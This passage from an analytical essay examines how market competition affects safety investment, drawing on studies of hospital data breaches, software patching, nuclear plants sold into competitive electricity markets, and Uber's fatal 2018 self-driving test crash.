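The other features were population, income and how long state law had required hospitals to disclose breaches. A 100-point rise in HHI was associated with about 5 per cent fewer breaches. By this estimate, a market with four equal hospitals (an HHI of 2,500) has about 23 per cent fewer breaches than a similar market with five (an HHI of 2,000).

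Gaynor and colleagues suggest that competing hospitals move money from data security, which patients cannot see, to things patients can see. Suppose a hospital can afford only one $1 million project this year. Better data security would reduce its expected losses by $1.1 million. A new maternity ward would bring in $1.5 million of profit in a city with five hospitals, by attracting patients from the other four, but only $200,000 in a town with no other hospital, where most patients would come anyway. So the city hospital builds the ward, and the town hospital improves security. If the city hospital had $2 million, it would do both, because both pay for themselves. The explanation therefore works only if money or managers' time is scarce.

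Gaynor and colleagues show that hospitals in competitive markets were more likely to train junior doctors, have ties to a medical school and belong to the Council of Teaching Hospitals. These are expensive signs of quality that patients can easily see. But teaching hospitals have more breaches. Kwon and Johnson (2015), in *The Market Effect of Healthcare Security*, found that the odds of a breach were about twice as high at academic hospitals as at others with similar patient numbers and technology. *Risk of data breaches at hospitals is greater at larger facilities* (2017), a news summary of research in JAMA Internal Medicine, reports the same pattern. Gaynor and colleagues' main estimates do not adjust for teaching status, so competitive markets may have more breaches simply because they have more teaching hospitals.

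### Hospital size and reporting

The estimated effect shrinks as the comparison takes more account of size.

| What the estimate measures | What it adjusts for | Change per 100-point rise in HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches in a market | Nothing | Down 8.7% |
| Breaches in a market | Total hospital beds | Down 6.3% |
| Breaches in a market | Beds, population, income, disclosure law | Down 5.1% |
| Breaches in a market | The same, with a more flexible adjustment for beds | Down 3.8% |
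| Odds of a breach at a given hospital | Features of the market and the hospital's own size | Down 1.3%, not statistically significant |

A further problem with the estimates for whole markets is that a market with fewer hospitals has fewer places where a breach can happen. If every hospital had the same chance of a breach, going from five hospitals to four would cut breaches by 20 per cent without any improvement in security, which is most of the 23 per cent in the main estimate. In practice the four would be larger, and larger hospitals have more breaches. Gaynor and colleagues estimate that an extra 100 beds raises a hospital's odds of a breach by about 35 per cent. At that rate, if five hospitals with 200 beds each became four with 250, breaches would fall by about 7 per cent even if security did not improve.

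Estimates for individual hospitals avoid the counting problem. Gaynor and colleagues studied 4,040 hospitals and found lower odds of a breach in concentrated markets in every version of the estimate, but the result was statistically significant only in the version that didn't control for market size or hospital size. The data are compatible with a modest effect of competition or with none.

Reporting could also distort the results, because a hospital that notices and discloses its breaches looks worse in the records than one that misses them. By August 2011, 46 states required hospitals to tell people whose data they had exposed, but the laws had taken effect at different times. Neither adjusting for this nor comparing markets within the same state made much difference. But hospitals in the same state can differ in how many breaches they notice. Large city hospitals may have better systems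 for detecting them, and cities tend to have more hospitals. Hospitals with more IT staff did report more breaches, although they may also have had more computers to protect.

Breaches are also a poor measure of spending on controls. Gaynor and colleagues had complete data, including security staffing, for 562 of their hospitals, and those with more security staff did not have clearly fewer breaches. Kwon and Johnson likewise found no clear relationship between breaches and the number of security programs a hospital used. Hospitals may hire security staff because they are frequent targets, which would hide any benefit. A more direct test would compare security staffing between hospitals in more and less competitive markets, but Gaynor and colleagues do not report that comparison.

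### Mergers as a possible experiment

Gaynor and colleagues compared different places over a single period, so they could not observe what happens when competition in a market changes. *Essays on Health Information Technologies* (Hydari, 2014), a doctoral thesis by one of those researchers, reports the same result from the same kind of comparison.

A merger between local hospitals changes market concentration on a known date. *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals* (Clement, 2023) compared merging hospitals with hospitals that would merge at least two years later. The chance of a breach between one year before a deal closed and one year after was about 6 per cent at the merging hospitals, compared with 3 per cent at the hospitals that merged later.

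The increase came mainly from hacking and began before the deal closed, when the hospitals still ran separate computer systems. In the year before closing, the chance of a hacking breach was 1.4 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent in the other group. Clement suggests that news of the merger attracts hackers. In the year after closing, the chance was 1.2 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent, which Clement attributes to the difficulty of joining incompatible systems.

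Breaches therefore rose as some of these markets were becoming more concentrated, the opposite of what Gaynor and colleagues' result suggests. But Clement measured the disruption around a merger, and having fewer rivals may have a different effect once the disruption has passed. A merger between hospitals in different towns also leaves competition in each town unchanged. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need to follow mergers between neighbouring hospitals for several years after the hospitals had combined their systems.

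The American Hospital Association, which represents hospitals that want regulators to approve their mergers, argues in *Mergers Help Health Systems Keep Patient Data Secure* (2019) that mergers improve security. It cites a journalistic investigation as evidence that large hospital groups protect medical images better. Kwon and Johnson's data slightly support this, since hospitals in larger groups had somewhat fewer breaches. That would be a benefit of scale, which a hospital could gain by joining a group without reducing local competition.

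### Whether patients leave after a breach

If patients avoided hospitals that had data breaches, competition would give hospitals a reason to protect patient data. The HITECH Act, a 2009 federal law, made breaches more visible by requiring hospitals to notify affected patients within 60 days of discovering one. If a breach affects more than 500 people, the hospital must also tell the media and the federal health department, which lists the breach on a public website.

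Kwon and Johnson tested whether patients respond to data breaches. They matched hospitals that had a breach between 2007 and 2013 with similar hospitals that did not, 761 in all, and compared changes in patient numbers. A breach had no clear effect within a year. But hospitals with more breaches over the previous three years lost outpatient visits and admissions, and so did hospitals whose breaches had exposed more records.

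The losses occurred only at hospitals that Kwon and Johnson classed as facing competition. At these hospitals, each additional breach over three years was associated with about 35 per cent fewer outpatient visits and 63 per cent fewer admissions than expected. These figures are hard to believe, because few hospitals could survive losing most of their admissions over a data breach. Mergers may explain part of the fall. Clement found that mergers make breaches more likely, and a merged hospital may also move patients to another site.

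The definition of competition is also questionable. Kwon and Johnson classed a hospital as facing competition if its local market share was between 1.42 and 17.55 per cent, the middle half of their sample. They counted hospitals with smaller shares as non-competitive, reasoning that breaches at such small hospitals get little media coverage, but a hospital with 1 per cent of a market must have many rivals nearby. The result is therefore better evidence about medium-sized hospitals than about competitive markets as a whole.

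Patients may be able to punish a hospital for a data breach only if they have somewhere else to go. In one survey that Kwon and Johnson cite, 57 per cent of people said they would want to find another healthcare provider if theirs lost their records. In other surveys, 71 per cent said they rarely left after a breach, and 67 per cent said it was too difficult to find a comparable provider.

Competition could lead hospitals to neglect security even if a breach would later lose them patients. About 3 per cent of the hospitals in Kwon and Johnson's data had a breach in any given year. If extra security halved that risk, it would have only about a 7 per cent chance of preventing a breach during a manager's five years in the job, and patients would be slow to react to a breach anyway. Spending the money on a new maternity ward instead would attract patients as soon as the ward opened.

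But if a breach made a hospital lose a third of its outpatient visits, a 3 per cent annual risk would be expensive, and a well-run hospital would pay to reduce it. Gaynor and colleagues suggest that hospitals in competitive markets may be miscalculating this risk. Most of the breaches they studied also came before the stricter federal rules could have had much effect, so hospitals may have had little experience of losing patients over a breach. Repeating the comparison with later breaches could show whether hospitals in competitive markets improved their security once breaches became more public.

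### Rivals with the same flaw

Software companies often use some of the same code, so one vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) may affect products from several companies. Each company has to release a patch, an update that fixes the flaw in its own product. Customers can then compare how long each company took.

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) used data on many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003 to compare how quickly companies patched flaws shared by different numbers of companies. Companies patched faster when direct rivals had the same flaw. They also patched faster when companies in other markets had it, even though those companies were not competing for the same customers.

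*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), an earlier version of the paper, explains why both groups matter. Buyers can compare a company with its direct rivals and penalise it for being slow, which speeds up a patch by an estimated average of 52 days. Any other company with the flaw, rival or not, may reveal it to attackers by releasing a patch first, and that threat speeds up a patch by an estimated 24 days or so.

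This is a better test of competition than comparing hospitals in different cities, because companies usually choose their code long before anyone finds the flaw. It still has weaknesses. A flaw that many companies share may attract more attention, or be easier to fix because the code's original developers supply a fix. That fix would help a company whether or not the others were its rivals, so it does not easily explain the additional effect of direct rivals. But rivals may use the shared code in more similar ways, which would make it easier for them to copy each other's patches.

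Competition does not eliminate delays in patching software. *The Attack of the Clones* examined 80 vulnerabilities in code shared by two applications. The median time between one application's patch and the other's was 11 days, and the longest was 118. During that time, attackers could study the first patch to learn how to attack users of the other application.

### Browsers that nobody pays for

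Jo (2024), however, found in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* that web browser makers released patches sooner between 2009 and 2018 when the market was more concentrated, though this benefit was weaker for a company that dominated the market.

An earlier version of the research, *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (2017), sets out the theory. Browsers are free, so their makers cannot attract users by cutting prices. They make money mostly by sending users to search engines, which sell advertising. Search companies provided more than 90 per cent of the revenue of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and in 2014 Google paid Apple $1 billion for searches from Safari. A browser maker benefits from security only if it gains or keeps users, each of whom brings in some advertising revenue. In Jo's model, its profit is

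a × [b + (1 − B) × s/S] − φ × s²/2

where a is the advertising revenue from serving the whole market, b is the share of users who will stay with this browser whatever happens, and B is the total share of such loyal users across all browsers. The browser's own level of security is s, S is the sum of all browsers' security levels, and φ sets how expensive security is. Users who are willing to switch divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to security. If n similar browsers compete, each chooses

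s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

When one of two equally secure browsers improves its security by 1 per cent, it gains about 0.25 per cent of the users who are willing to switch. One of eight browsers gains about 0.11 per cent. The improvement costs the same in both cases, so the maker with seven rivals has less reason to pay for it. On a scale where two competing makers would each choose a security level of 100, four would each choose 87 and eight would each choose 66. A single maker would choose zero, because everyone needs a browser and would use its browser anyway. Loyal users also weaken the incentive, and if half of all users would never switch, every browser's level of security falls by 29 per cent.

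In the model, a monopolist provides no security. This result is extreme because the model leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's other products, and people who would use the web less if it were dangerous. It also assumes that users can judge how secure a browser is, which most people probably can't.

Jo tested the model on 586 cases from 2007 to 2016 in which a browser maker learned of a vulnerability and later patched it. Patches took 100 days on average. The number of browsers with more than 0.5 per cent of the market varied between four and eight, and patches tended to come about five days sooner with each browser fewer. For a browser with at least 40 per cent of the market, having fewer rivals appeared to slow patches down. This reversal was statistically significant in only one of Jo's two methods.

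About three quarters of the cases involved Microsoft's Internet Explorer. All browsers faced the same number of competitors at any given time, so the test mostly compares one company's patches in different years. Jo adjusted for a steady trend over time, but Microsoft could have changed its patching process for reasons unrelated to the number of browsers.

Jo also found that patches came about 49 days sooner when a vulnerability became public within the usual deadline. This looks like a much larger effect than that of competition, but part of the 49-day difference is probably due to fast patches causing early disclosure. The programmes that reported these flaws often published the details once a patch was available.

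### Company size and comparison

Arora and colleagues' result can hold alongside Jo's because a new rival gives customers another product to compare but also leaves each company with a smaller share of the market. In the 2005 version of Arora and colleagues' research, companies with 10 per cent higher sales of a product patched it about 2.5 days sooner. If that relationship also holds for larger differences in sales, a company with half the sales would take about 18 days longer. A patch costs roughly the same to write however many customers it protects, so a smaller company has less reason to release one quickly.

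When rivals share a flaw, users can compare how quickly each company patches it, and the benefit of that comparison appears to outweigh this loss of scale. Many browser flaws affect only one browser, so users have no other company's patch for comparison. An additional rival then reduces each company's share without making a slow patch much more obvious. Neither study tests this explanation directly. A good test would compare browser flaws that affect one product with those that affect several, over the same period.

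Competition can also create security problems when companies customise software to make their products stand out. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) describes research on phone makers that customise Google's Android system for this reason and may introduce security flaws in the process. The researchers proposed fines that would make it worthwhile for phone makers to invest a certain amount in security.

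### Preventing flaws and repairing them

The hospital studies count failures, so they reflect how well hospitals prevent them. The software studies measure how quickly companies repair known flaws. Customers can see how quickly a company makes repairs because the dates become public, but they cannot easily see how carefully it wrote and tested its code before release. A company could therefore respond to competition by patching quickly while spending less on testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* reports that one speaker at a security conference said many American companies put getting products to market ahead of security. The patching studies cannot show whether competition makes this worse.

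There is better evidence that publicity speeds up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* found that publishing a vulnerability immediately made the patch arrive almost 29 days sooner. Disclosure lets customers see that a company is being slow, but attackers also learn about the flaw, so the company may hurry because its customers are in more danger. Disclosure helps overall only if the benefit of the faster patch outweighs that added danger.

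Patching delays matter more as attackers get faster. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) cites figures from the security company Rapid7 showing that the median time between a vulnerability's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of those known to be under attack fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. Rapid7 sells security services and benefits from urgency about attacks. But if its figures are right, even the five-day difference that Jo associates with one fewer browser could determine whether a patch arrives before the attacks do.

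Avramidis, Panagopoulos and Dam (2026), in *Customer data privacy & security as a firm strategy*, found that competition strongly motivated companies to improve their privacy practices. They used an instrumental variable that combines broad changes in the economy with each company's exposure to them. Investing in privacy lowered the risk of lawsuits, but it also lowered revenue or the company's market value relative to its assets. The finding is compatible with Gaynor and colleagues' explanation because companies can use privacy as a selling point, while a hospital gains little from upgrading a system that no patient will notice. However, better privacy practices do not necessarily mean fewer breaches.

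Certification could in principle make a hidden control visible. Gaynor and colleagues suggest requiring hospitals to certify that they meet a minimum standard of data protection. Kwon and Johnson's results suggest that patients may take little notice. Under the HITECH Act, hospitals could certify that they used electronic records in approved ways, but those that did saw no clear increase in patients. If data protection certificates worked the same way, hospitals would have little reason to join a voluntary scheme. A compulsory scheme could still help, because no hospital could fall below the standard to save money for a maternity ward.

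## Nuclear plants sold into competitive electricity markets

Between 1999 and 2007, American utilities sold nearly half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to sell their power at market prices. The rest stayed under price regulation, and the same agency regulated safety at both groups. The sales are therefore a rare natural experiment on competition and safety in a hazardous industry. Researchers who compared the two groups found little sign that safety got worse at the reactors that were sold. One study found that it improved, though a replication cast doubt on how much.

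Nuclear reactors are only partly automated, because trained operators run them, but they rely on an automatic shutdown system. When this system detects a dangerous fault, it drops control rods into the core and stops the nuclear reaction without operator approval. Engineers call this a scram, and it puts great stress on the plant's equipment.

### From regulated prices to market prices

Under the old system, a utility had a monopoly in its area, and regulators set prices that covered its running costs and a return on its investments. If a reactor stopped, the utility ran a more expensive plant instead and usually passed the extra cost on to customers, so an outage generally cost the owner little. Some states, however, had begun to reward utilities for keeping their reactors running.

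In the late 1990s many states opened electricity generation to competition and encouraged utilities to sell their power plants. Of the 103 reactors then in use, utilities sold 36 between 1999 and 2002 and 12 more between 2004 and 2007. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to save money, while others expected them to manage the reactors better.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees reactor safety, commissioned *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001), a study of industries that had already gone through similar changes. The study reports mixed results.

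| Industry | What companies did after deregulation | Effects on safety |
|---|---|---|
| US airlines | Left more time between engine overhauls | No rise in engine failures, according to one study |
| US railways | Halved their staff but spent five times as much on track | Better safety overall, especially from better track, but investigators linked some major accidents to fatigue and low staffing |
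| British nuclear power | Cut staff and used more contractors | Managers paid more attention to reliable equipment, but inspectors worried about lost expertise |

Safety held up best where it also helped a company produce more. The link between financial trouble and safety problems was strongest at small, unprofitable companies. These results may not carry over to American reactors, according to the study, because all three industries had other advantages at the time, such as better technology in aviation and large subsidies in British nuclear power.

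### Hausman's comparison

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a difference-in-differences design to compare changes at the sold reactors with changes at those that stayed regulated. Hausman also adjusted for differences between plants, including size and type.

The study used four measures of safety: "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction, chiefly emergency shutdowns), fires, the more serious NRC enforcement actions, and workers' exposure to radiation. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to other reactors, even though the sold reactors were producing more electricity and so had more opportunities for something to go wrong.

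Hausman calls the estimates "noisy" because unsafe events are rare, but reports that they held up in several versions of the analysis. As a rough calculation of the noise, suppose a researcher follows two groups of 50 reactors for eight years before the sales and eight years after, and each reactor has 0.7 emergency shutdowns a year (close to the actual average in the 2000s). Each group would have about 280 shutdowns in each period. Chance alone would give the estimated effect a standard error of about 12 per cent, so shutdowns would have to fall by about a fifth for the change to be statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

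### Why market prices might improve maintenance

The sales changed who paid for an outage. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that reactors' operating performance rose by about 10 per cent with deregulation and the mergers that accompanied it, mainly because outages became shorter. The extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year. A replication, *Electricity Market Deregulation* (2019), confirmed the rise in output with more years of data.

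A reactor costs little more to run than to leave idle, so nearly all the revenue from an extra hour is profit. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, puts the profit at about $120,000 an hour for a typical plant. Suppose such a plant has a worn pump with a one-in-four chance of failing this year and causing a ten-day outage. The outage would cost $28.8 million, so the expected loss is $7.2 million. An owner who sells at market prices would pay $3 million for a new pump to avoid that loss. A regulated utility can usually charge customers for either the pump or the outage, so it has less reason to replace the pump.

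The new pump also makes the plant safer, because an emergency shutdown strains equipment and depends on the safety systems working. Hausman suggests that the new owners improved management and maintenance for this reason, which raised both output and safety. In the cost model from the first section, the sale raised B, the loss the firm itself bears, for every failure that stops the reactor.

But the same change could weaken other controls. According to the NRC study, a deregulated owner can no longer automatically pass the cost of safety work on to customers. A second backup generator, for example, might prevent a meltdown if the plant lost its outside power supply, but it would not increase production in a normal year. We therefore expect an owner selling at market prices to spend more on controls that keep a reactor running, and possibly less on those that matter only in a disaster. Emergency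 shutdowns mostly reflect the controls that keep a reactor running.

### The replication

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the evidence on initiating events. After they corrected several problems with the data and methods, the effect of a sale was much smaller and less statistically significant. It was not significant when they used only data from before 2008, or when they left out 2008 and 2009. In the two-page *Comment*, Hausman (2019) replied to the issues they raised.

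The dependence on two years is a reason for doubt. Half of the sales were complete by 2001, so if new owners quickly improved maintenance, the benefit should have been visible well before 2008. But maintenance may have improved more slowly, since new managers need time to replace equipment and retrain staff, and some reactors were sold later. Leaving out years also makes any real effect harder to detect. Lei and Tsai's criticism concerns initiating events, so it does not directly affect the results for fires, enforcement actions or radiation exposure.

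Neither study found that the sales made reactors less safe by these measures. This is evidence against the widespread neglect of safety that critics expected. It does not rule out a modest decline, because a comparison too noisy to confirm a 10 per cent improvement could also miss a 10 per cent deterioration.

Emergency shutdowns also have causes that the owner does not control. Tsai's *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety* examined grid faults reported by 104 reactors between 1990 and 2011. Faults that shut down a reactor or cut off its outside power became more likely after a region set up a competitive electricity market, mainly because the grid now carried more power over longer distances, not because it was poorly maintained. These extra faults could have hidden some of the improvement at the sold reactors. Competition can therefore create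 a safety risk even if every plant owner is careful. The risk is serious because a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. At Fukushima in 2011, three cores melted after an earthquake cut off outside power and a tsunami destroyed the backup generators.

### Cost cutting before the sales

The comparison depends on the condition of the reactors before they were sold, and some had been in serious trouble. *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities* (MacAvoy and Rosenthal, 2001) describes a New England utility whose managers began cutting costs aggressively in the mid-1980s and continued despite objections from employees, regulators and the public. In 1996 the NRC barred the company from running its Millstone nuclear plants until the company had rebuilt them, and its power plants later went to auction.

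Northeast was still a regulated utility when it made the cuts, so regulated prices did not guarantee safety. But its managers were following a competitive strategy, and one reviewer of MacAvoy and Rosenthal's later book on the company describes regulation there as "giving way to competition." If utilities cut costs to prepare for competition, some of the harm from competition would have occurred before the sales. A before-and-after comparison would then include the recovery in the benefit of the sale, although the NRC would have required repairs under any owner. For emergency shutdowns, the comparison could instead make the sale look worse than it was, because a reactor that was closed for a year before the sale could not have had one during that time.

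MacAvoy and Rosenthal put most of the blame on the company's governance. Shareholders lost heavily in the shutdown, but the managers who had taken the risk lost much less, and the board did not restrain them. An incentive to keep a plant running works only if it applies to the people who decide on maintenance.

### What the safety measures missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in the six-inch steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten away the steel over several years. Only a thin steel lining still held back the pressurised water. It was not designed to do so, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC later estimated that the lid would have failed after another 2 to 13 months of operation. The core would then probably have melted unless the backup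 systems worked.

*Nuclear Regulation* (GAO, 2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, explains how the damage went unnoticed. The NRC rates plants partly on indicators such as unplanned power changes, and from April 2000 it gave Davis-Besse only green ratings, the best possible. Yet boric acid had clogged the plant's radiation monitors hundreds of times since 1998, and workers had cleaned the air coolers 28 times in under three years, though the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. The NRC's inspectors at the plant knew of these signs but did not realise what they meant.

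Here the wish to keep the reactor running worked against safety. For more than a decade, the owner, FirstEnergy, had put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of its cost. In 2000, workers left some of the acid on the lid because the restart schedule gave them too little time to remove it. The following year, the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect the tubes by 31 December, which required a shutdown. FirstEnergy asked to wait until a refuelling stop planned for the end of March, and the two sides agreed on mid-February.

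Maintenance that prevents an unplanned outage improves both profit and safety, but an inspection that requires an outage costs money immediately. Stopping a typical plant for a week costs about $20 million, at $120,000 an hour. FirstEnergy would still have saved money by finding the corrosion early, because the two-year closure and the repairs cost it about $640 million. Like Knight Capital, it had a strong financial reason to prevent the failure and misjudged the danger. One plant is not enough to show whether competition makes such mistakes more common, but Davis-Besse shows that a reactor can score well on routine measures while it gets closer to a disaster.

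Meltdowns are too rare for a count of them to reveal much about whether selling a plant changes its risk. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year and a sale doubled it, the chance that 48 reactors would go ten years without a meltdown would fall only from about 95 to 91 per cent. Hausman acknowledges that researchers cannot measure the risk of catastrophe directly and have to assume that it rises and falls with the smaller events. Owners have a similar difficulty. *Managing Safety‐Related Disruptions*, a study of 101 American reactors, notes that firms may underinvest in assessing rare, severe risks because the benefits are hard to trace.

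A meltdown also raises the judgment-proof problem, because the damage could exceed what the owner is able to pay, as in Shavell's example of the $100 million utility. The owner does bear almost all the cost of a week's outage. Hausman concludes that private incentives for nuclear safety are inadequate and that strict regulation is always necessary.

### Conditions that other industries may lack

Several features of the nuclear industry probably helped to keep reactors safe after the sales:

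- The NRC keeps inspectors permanently at every plant and can stop an unsafe one from running. By 2004 it had formally ordered only one operating plant to close, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep. But it also kept Millstone and Davis-Besse shut until it was satisfied with the repairs, so owners had good reason to fear a long closure.
- Plants also answer to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a non-profit body that the industry set up to monitor its members' safety. Competing companies accept this partly because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them.
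- The sales brought many reactors under experienced operators. Davis and Wolfram report that three companies came to control a third of the country's nuclear capacity. Competition in selling electricity therefore increased while the ownership of reactors became more concentrated, and researchers cannot easily separate the effects of the two on safety.
- Reactors were very profitable to run, because their fuel cost much less than the coal and gas that rival plants burned. The owners could afford maintenance and had a lot to lose from a shutdown.

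Reactor owners also face little of the pressure that led brokers to drop their pre-trade checks. A reactor normally runs at full power and sells everything it produces, and buyers cannot distinguish its electricity from other electricity. Owners do not lose customers to rivals by adding monitoring, so d in the cost model is close to zero unless the control requires the reactor to shut down or reduce output. The nuclear results are therefore most relevant to firms whose failures interrupt their own sales and least relevant to firms that gain customers by being faster or first.

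Even for reactors, the incentive to prevent outages depends on future profits. Suppose a $10 million repair would prevent 40 hours of outages a year. At $120,000 an hour, it would save $4.8 million a year and pay for itself in a little over two years, so an owner planning to close the plant in two years would skip it. If electricity prices halved, the repair would take more than four years to pay for itself. Hausman warns that the findings may not hold for a plant nearing closure, where the regulator matters most.

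The NRC will cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The cut combines changes that the commission approved in March 2026, others from 2025 and some that are still proposals. Each plant will keep at least two resident inspectors. The NRC justifies the cut by the industry's strong safety record. But GAO found that Davis-Besse had received fewer inspections for much the same reason: the NRC considered its owner a good performer. In the earlier cases that the NRC studied, British nuclear inspectors hired extra staff before privatisation, while the American aviation regulator lost staff around the time of deregulation and later found that it had too few.

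The cut in inspections applies to both market-price and regulated reactors, so researchers could eventually test whether close inspection explains the sold reactors' good record. If it does, their safety should decline relative to that of the regulated reactors as inspections become less frequent. Emergency shutdowns are so rare that a small change in their rate would take many years to detect, and corrosion like that at Davis-Besse might not appear in the figures.

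## Self-driving car testing at Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Unlike the owners of nuclear plants, Uber, Cruise and Waymo were racing to reach customers first with self-driving taxis, and many safeguards slowed them down. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged one along a street in 2023. Both companies' self-driving taxi projects later ended. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and studies have found that they have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. None of the three companies publishes its full spending on safety, so the evidence covers which controls they had and how well those worked.

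### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car traveling at 39 mph hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo. One employee, called the operator, sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. Electronic trading had no such inquiry after Knight Capital's failure. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict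 her path. Uber had also not designed the system to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks.

The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, had looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

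Four other controls were missing or weak:

- **Factory emergency braking.** The Volvo came with a system that could detect pedestrians and brake. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
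- **A second person.** Until autumn 2017, one employee watched the road while another recorded problems. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet that made recording easier.
- **Monitoring of the operator.** Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the year before the crash, so it had reason to look more often. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.
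- **A safety plan.** Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no safety department. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

Uber was therefore relying almost entirely on one person's attention. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and the NTSB notes that they get worse as the automation gets better. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber's self-driving unit also had little warning from its crash record, because in 33 of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, another vehicle had hit Uber's car.

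When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the two braking systems. It also put two people in each car and installed cameras that sent an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber could therefore resolve the conflict with the factory brakes, at least at the new top speed of 25 mph, but doing so took engineering time. It was also testing on a single one-mile loop, so the safer testing progressed much more slowly.

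### What the record says about deadlines and rivals

The NTSB blames the gaps in Uber's risk controls on an inadequate safety culture, but this does not explain why the culture was weak. The best evidence of pressure for speed is Uber's decision to remove the second employee from its test cars. Uber told the NTSB that using one operator per car allowed it to put more test cars on the road. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the change doubled the miles that a pair of drivers could log.

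Uber could probably have afforded to keep a second operator in each car. It had 254 operators in Tempe and would have needed about as many again to do the same amount of testing with two people in each car. If each cost $60,000 a year, they would have added about $15 million, or 2.5 per cent, to the self-driving unit's annual spending, which a 2018 Business Insider investigation put at $600 million. Tempe was only one of five test sites, but the figure suggests that Uber cared more about the pace of testing than about the operators' wages.

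Uber's test cars needed human intervention far more often than its rivals' cars did. Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*, citing the New York Times, reports that Uber's cars were missing a target of 13 miles between interventions, while Waymo's averaged almost 5,600. The Lowdown Blog (2018) gives 1,250 miles for Cruise. The Uber figure comes from Arizona and the other two from California, so they are only roughly comparable, but differences in roads are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

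Uber also had deadlines. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) relays reports that the company planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018 and had dropped the second employee despite some staff members' safety concerns. Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees, who described pressure to catch up with competitors. Managers feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close the unit, and they were preparing a demonstration ride for him around April and a public one at the end of the year.

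In November 2017, an Uber product manager's document set a goal of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for the year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They gave safety as the reason, because a sudden false alarm could cause a crash. One employee pointed out that gentler responses would also make the ride smoother. Any influence of the demonstration on the engineers is an inference, and any influence of competition from Waymo or Cruise is a further inference. Business Insider's sources were anonymous, and some were plainly angry with their managers.

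Fear of closure could still explain why a company in last place would take more risk than the leader. Suppose cutting a safety check speeds up progress but adds a 2 per cent chance of a crash that ends the project. If the faster progress raises a trailing project's chance of keeping its funding from 50 to 60 per cent, its chance of survival rises from 50 to about 59 per cent. A leading project that could only raise its chance of funding from 97 to 98 per cent would see its chance of survival fall from 97 to about 96 per cent, so it would have a reason to keep the check.

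The way companies measured progress may have made this worse. According to Business Insider, Uber acknowledged in its safety report that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives". If managers want more miles without human help, employees may hesitate to take the wheel when they should. California requires companies to publish how often their systems disengage. The NTSB cites a criticism that a company could improve its figures by making its system slower to hand over control, in which case publishing them could encourage companies to take more risk.

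No common rule required a second operator. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with a person in the car. The federal government asked developers for safety reports but did not require them. Only 16 had submitted one by late 2019, although 62 held California testing permits earlier that year. After the crash, Pennsylvania published guidance asking for either two people or one specially trained operator in any car tested above 25 mph. The guidance was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied for its permit, and all used two people. State officials said the permit served as a stamp of approval, which suggests that a voluntary standard can work when companies value the approval.

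### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

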